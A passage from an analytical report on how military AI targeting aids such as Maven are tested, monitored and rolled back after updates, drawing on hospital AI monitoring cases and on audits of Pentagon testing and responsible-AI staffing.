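2. They slip them into the normal queue without marking them.
3. The system records what the analyst does and stops any resulting report before it goes onward.
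4. Testers score the decision and tell the analyst afterwards.

Seeding is the only one of these methods that can quickly expose an analyst who has stopped checking, because she will accept planted errors that testers know are errors. If 20 analysts each receive ten planted images per shift, testers gain 200 verified decisions a day. They would have the 370 decisions in two days and the 3,800 in 19, before any allowance for repeated mistakes by the same analyst. Both periods fit within a monthly update cycle, and the planted images would take up about 1% of the analysts' workload.

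The planted images must look ordinary. If most of them contain a vehicle, vehicles will become more common in the queue and analysts will grow more alert. If the images come from an old sensor, analysts may learn to spot them. In live targeting, a failure in step 3 could also send a false target to a unit that fires on it, a risk that seeding doesn't carry in training. Testers can plant only the kinds of case they have thought of.

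### Going back to the old version

*Rollback* limits the damage once another method has found a problem, but it does not detect problems itself. The programme keeps the previous model and its settings installed and decides in advance which results will trigger a return to them. When those results occur, it restores the old version and tells the operators. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a rollback plan for every update, preset thresholds for warning and for suspending the system, and finding the cause of a problem before retraining.

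But a rollback is another change of model for the analyst. Suppose she has adapted to the update in the night-image example. She accepts the night images and checks 200 daylight images that include all the daylight errors, which gives the team 97%. Because this is below the old 98%, the programme restores the old model. Until she notices the change, she accepts the old model's 100 errors on night images and adds about 20 of her own on daylight images, which that model always got right. The team's accuracy drops to 88%, lower than at any point after the update.

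If the programme had gone back to the old model on the first day, her old habits would still have fitted it and the team would have returned to 98%. Rollback therefore works best before operators adapt, but a small loss may take more than a month to detect. After a late rollback, analysts need the same warning and practice as after an update. Rollback also does little good if the enemy has since changed its camouflage and the old model no longer finds the trucks.

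### What hospitals caught and missed

Hospitals have better records than armies, but many still monitor AI informally. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring that relies on user comments, occasional audits and reports of harm. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants weren't monitoring their AI at all, many because their projects were still at an early stage.

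The Mayo Clinic did more, and its weekly counts of algorithm runs showed that two algorithms had stopped running. In one case, someone had changed the label on a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the software. Before formal monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results themselves.

Another fault took far longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail on large, thin-sliced images, many of them from a new type of scanner. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%, and each staff report looked like a separate problem. The team found the pattern only at the annual review. Specialists who received no output drew the outlines from scratch, and their median time per case rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

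Those failures produced no output, so staff knew about each one immediately. If an algorithm had returned slightly worse outlines instead, staff would have had much less to report.

In Moscow, monitoring detected a change but couldn't establish its cause. An expert graded 20 AI results a month in 2021 and 80 a month in 2022, about 0.2% of the total. The grades dipped in months 15 and 16. Vasilev and colleagues attribute this to a new expert, who took over in month 15, but the developer had also installed a major update that month. A separate test on 100 mammograms doesn't rule out the update as the cause. The share of diseased cases that the AI caught rose from 84% to 92%, but the share of healthy ones it passed fell from 86% to 78%, so a stricter expert and a model with more false alarms are both plausible explanations. The researchers could have separated the two explanations if the old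 and new experts had graded the same cases for a month.

Advocates of fast fielding can still reply that monitoring covers the real enemy, workload and sensors, which no trial fully reproduces. Rao and colleagues agree that most testing before release happens in controlled settings that can't account for real-world dynamics. The Google system had done well on 115,973 stored cases but still went wrong within two weeks on live ones.

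That example supports shadow running more than fielding first, because the researchers found the fault while the AI was not influencing anyone's care. There had also been a warning in the stored cases, where the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner, compared with 6.3% on the older model from the same manufacturer. A trial using images from the equipment then in use might have revealed the problem earlier.

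A programme that uses monitoring in place of a trial has to start monitoring before the update. It needs random second looks or planted cases while analysts are still using the old version, or it will have no earlier score to compare with the new one.

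## Can team trials be made quick enough to repeat?

Much of the dispute over updates depends on how long a trial takes. In the earlier comparison, fielding an urgent update to the vehicle aid at once led to 42 missed vehicles, while waiting for even a 14-day trial led to 126. Waiting for a two-day trial would lead to only 18 (0.9 × 10 × 2), so even the urgent update would be worth testing first. The two options would lead to equal numbers of missed vehicles if the trial took a little under five days.

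That assumes the trial catches every bad update. If a two-day trial caught only half of them, the expected number of missed vehicles would be 39, with 18 from waiting and 21 from the bad updates that got through. That is hardly better than skipping the trial. A short trial would also fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new frontier models, but it narrows the dispute only if it still detects the effects on operators that tests of the model miss.

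### Standing crews and recorded missions

Trials take longer partly because units have to release analysts and testers have to train them. A *standing test crew* removes most of that delay. It might consist of 20 analysts who already know the aid and the test procedure and are on call for each release. With monthly releases, 14-day trials would take 3,360 analyst-days a year (12 × 14 × 20), while two-day trials would take 480. However, analysts who take part repeatedly may stop behaving like ordinary users.

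Testers can also save time by replaying recorded missions. They store everything that reached an analyst during a real shift, including images, messages and arrival times, and later present it to a trial crew with the new model's output. Replay keeps the real workload, and two groups can work through the same shift with different versions of the model. But nothing the analyst does can affect what happens next. If she wants a drone to take a second look at a suspicious shape, the recording can't provide the new images. She may also remember what she saw, so testers can use each recording only once per analyst.

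Replay needs an archive that testers can rely on. DOT&E uses one managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses. After DOT&E's reorganisation in 2025, a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own archive.

### Simulators joined to live systems

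In a simulator, the enemy can react. Crews use real or replica equipment while computers generate the aircraft and defences around them, and some set-ups connect real units to the same scenario. The best-known example is the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment in Maryland, whose late arrival delayed the aircraft's operational test. Pilots fly in replica cockpits against simulated defences. They had completed 64 scored missions by September 2023, and testers judged whether each mission was achieved, though most of the results are classified.

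Those missions show that building a simulator can take longer than the trial it is meant to shorten. Once the simulator exists, later trials should be much faster, as long as engineers keep it up to date with the aircraft's software and with what is known about the enemy. The missions completed only one initial test, so they don't show how quickly a programme could repeat one for every update.

The vehicle aid would need only an ordinary workstation and artificial images. But a vision model may make different errors on artificial images than on photographs, and analysts would be tested against an error boundary they will never encounter in the field. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies to require iterative testing with digital twins and continuing input from users. The department fully agreed with seven of that audit's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and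 rejected one.

### Testing only the images that changed

A trial could also leave out everything the update didn't affect. In the night-image example, the old and new models give different answers on 130 of 1,000 images. The new model corrects the old one's errors on 90 night images but makes new errors on 40 daylight images. At 30 seconds an image, an analyst could judge those 130 in 65 minutes, instead of more than eight hours for all 1,000.

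The table shows how many errors the team makes on each group of images. In the first two columns, the analyst accepts the model's daylight answers and judges night images herself, with 90% accuracy. In the last column, she has lost trust in the new model and judges everything herself.

| Images | Old model, old habits | New model, old habits | New model, analyst judges everything |
|---|---|---|---|
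| 130 that changed | 9 | 49 | 13 |
| 870 that didn't change | 11 | 11 | 87 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 100 |

If the analyst keeps her old habits, all 40 extra errors are on the changed images, where the team's accuracy falls from 93% to 62%. Under the formula used earlier for field monitoring, testers need about 25 decisions per version to detect a fall that large, compared with 370 to detect the fall from 98% to 94% across all the images. A real trial would need more than 25, because one or two analysts could make that many decisions by themselves.

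However, she probably wouldn't keep her old habits in such a trial. The new model is wrong on all 40 daylight images in the reduced set, but on only one in 20 daylight images in a normal queue. After a few absurd answers, she would stop accepting them, and the trial would record far fewer than 49 errors. She would then go back to a normal queue, where the same errors are much harder to notice.

Testers can avoid this by keeping the normal mix of images and focusing mainly on the decisions about changed ones. They would need about 190 images per version to include 25 that changed, which is still only about half of the 370. However, the analyst would have to look at many images that contribute little to the comparison.

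A trial that uses only the changed images would miss a more serious problem, shown in the last column. If the update makes the analyst distrust the model, her errors on the 130 changed images rise only from 9 to 13, which testers could easily put down to chance. Across all 1,000 images, her errors rise from 20 to 100, and nearly all the added errors are on images where the model's answer stayed the same.

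A trial of about an hour would also miss fatigue late in a shift, the effect of a slower display on a growing backlog, and whatever analysts learn about the new version over the following weeks. Recording how often analysts judge images by hand would give testers some warning. If that rate doubled after an update, the trial should continue even if the scores on the changed images looked good.

The reduced set is more useful for rejecting updates than for approving them. If analysts still accept half of the 40 wrong answers when errors are this concentrated, they are unlikely to catch a larger share in a normal queue.

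### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

In a *sequential trial*, testers check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War. For the vehicle aid, it could work like this:

1. Testers choose two possibilities to compare, for example that the team is still right 98% of the time or that it has fallen to 94%.
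2. They start with a ratio of 1. Each wrong decision multiplies it by 3 (0.06 / 0.02), because errors are three times as likely if the team has got worse. Each right decision multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.94 / 0.98).
3. If the ratio reaches 16, they reject the update. If it falls to 0.21, they accept it.

These limits give roughly a 5% chance of rejecting an update that leaves the team at 98% accuracy and a 20% chance of accepting one that lowers it to 94%. The team would pass if it got its first 38 decisions right. If its accuracy was still 98%, the trial would take about 75 decisions on average, compared with about 130 in a fixed-length trial with the same error rates. If its true accuracy was between 94% and 98%, the trial could run much longer, so testers should also set a maximum number of decisions.

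Stopping early would save little time in a trial of the vehicle aid. Twenty analysts would make 38 decisions within minutes, after seeing only about two images each. That is too soon for anyone to adapt to the update, lose trust in the model or fall behind. To see those effects, testers would need to run the trial for at least a shift or two, and by then they would have far more than 75 decisions. Stopping early saves more time when each result takes longer to produce, as in a simulated air battle that takes an hour and produces one result.

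Testers also have to set the limits before the trial starts, because stopping whenever the scores look good would pass too many bad updates.

### What the 18th Airborne Corps does with Maven

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has come close to making team trials routine. Its *Scarlet Dragon* exercises began in 2020 around a table in the headquarters basement and now take place three times a year, according to the Department of War. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early exercise. Software scanned satellite images and suggested a target, soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

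The software became the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find targets, choose between them and pass them to firing units. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the exercises as operational tests within a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production. They start with basic simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers and testers work alongside the soldiers. All the main US services and members of NATO have taken part, and US Central Command was the first regional command to be the main participant (DefenseScoop, *XVIII Airborne Corps, other units test their data prowess at Scarlet Dragon*, 2023).

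The corps matched its development cycle to its quarterly exercises, which largely kept results from arriving after a version had left service. Each cycle ends with soldiers using the new software, so no one has to organise a separate trial. If the models changed every month, two out of three versions would miss the exercise. Quarterly updates can still be fast enough to respond to drift. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, they worked with the developers to improve it.

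The corps' commander judged progress by how efficiently the unit handled targets, not by whether developers had met software milestones. In the best-known result, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, repeated the comparison in 2026.

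This result does at least cover people and software working together, and the difference is too large to ignore. But it measures the number of staff needed, not how many targets were correctly identified, and it compares exercises that used practice targets with a real war. It also can't show whether any particular update helped, because so much else had changed since 2003.

The exercises also change. One recent exercise flew a rocket launcher in on a cargo aircraft while it received targeting data through Maven. *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners* (Hocson, 2026) describes another, in August 2026, that included a live evaluation of sensors for detecting drones. This variety is good for training, but it makes scores hard to compare between exercises. Testers could add a comparable set of unfamiliar images to every exercise and score how soldiers handled them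 with the old and new versions of the software.

### The 60% and 84% figures

According to the most widely quoted figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the corps' human analysts. These figures appear to come from the Bloomberg article that OODA Loop excerpted in February 2024. Developers have since had more than two years to retrain or replace the models measured, so the figures don't show how accurate Maven is now.

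Even in 2024, one figure was for the software alone and the other for people alone, so neither showed how well analysts did with Maven. The team could have beaten 84% if people and software missed different objects, or done worse if analysts accepted the software's mistakes.

More recent public figures measure volume. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, put its capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). She also warned that the speed of the process is eroding the ability to cross-check. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a newer accuracy figure, either for the system alone or for the system and its users together. Such a figure matters more at five times the volume, because the same error rate would produce five times as many mistakes.

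### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in 2025, have used a more controlled format. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, work through scenarios with software developers nearby. Teams with AI tools can be compared with teams without them, a comparison missing from the published Scarlet Dragon results.

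In the second experiment, held in Las Vegas in 2025, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated about 30 times as many options as human teams working without it. But Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said afterwards that not all the options were viable. Measuring only speed and quantity would not have revealed this, and a battle manager in a hurry might miss it too.

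DASH shows that the military can have operators try new software in a short event and get a comparison quickly. However, it tests prototypes on people who are new to them. To learn how an update affects established habits, the Air Force would have to bring back battle managers who had used the previous version for months.

### When crews become expert testers

Faster trials make it more tempting to use the same people every time. An analyst who has been through ten updates knows that something has changed and looks for it. Suppose a standing crew catches 30 of the 40 new daylight errors in the night-image example and makes no extra mistakes. Its accuracy falls from 98% to 97%, so the update looks nearly harmless. For ordinary analysts who catch none of the new errors, accuracy falls to 94%.

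Scoring the same crew with both versions of the software cancels out differences in general skill, but not the crew's unusual ability to adapt. Scarlet Dragon has a similar weakness as an acceptance test, because the soldiers who take part also help shape the software. The Pentagon's guidance calls for operators who took no part in development.

Rotating the crew would help. If a crew of 20 replaced five members before each monthly trial, nobody would take part in more than four trials. Between trials, members could work ordinary shifts with the fielded version to keep the habits that the next update might disrupt. They also shouldn't be told which images have changed.

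Testers should score the newcomers separately. Five people are too few to represent the force in any one month, but over a year the programme would collect results from 60. If newcomers regularly lost four points after an update and experienced members lost one, testers would know roughly how far the standing crew's results understated the harm. They could then set a stricter pass mark or go back to fresh crews.

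Even without that correction, a standing crew is useful for screening. If people who are unusually good at spotting changes do badly with an update, ordinary users will probably do badly too, and the programme can reject it within days. A good result is weaker evidence, especially when the update replaces the model or widens its role. Expert crews can also distrust every new version and check too much, which is another reason to compare them with newcomers.

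### Who is left to oversee the trials

Quick trials need a lot of preparation. Someone has to maintain the crews and recordings, approve the stopping rules and check that a short trial hasn't left out the hard part. DOT&E has to approve the plans for programmes on its oversight list, but it has lost many of the staff who would do so.

GAO's audit of June 2026 lists the office's authorised civilian positions before and after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts in May 2025:

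| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, the office had regained about a quarter of the posts it lost, most of them in space and cyber. The area covering land warfare had gained only one. The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. But the number of posts fell faster, so there were about four programmes per post in January 2026, compared with three before the cuts.

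The office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services might use the rapid middle-tier route to avoid some tests. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of efforts on that route, but in February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 active ones, according to Military Times.

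Hegseth said he cut the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, because an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports that his memo limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Former senior defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned of losing independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The auditors did find that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The Pentagon responded to the audit with technical comments, and in June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing its workforce and workload after questions from Congress.

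The Pentagon's AI office is short of people too. Its Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports the audit's findings that the division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April.

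The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

Officials in the AI office told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured under the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The department's responsible AI council did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025, which the officials blamed on other priorities, such as writing guidance for generative AI. The Pentagon agreed with the audit's two recommendations, which were to address the division's staffing needs and give the council a formal charter.
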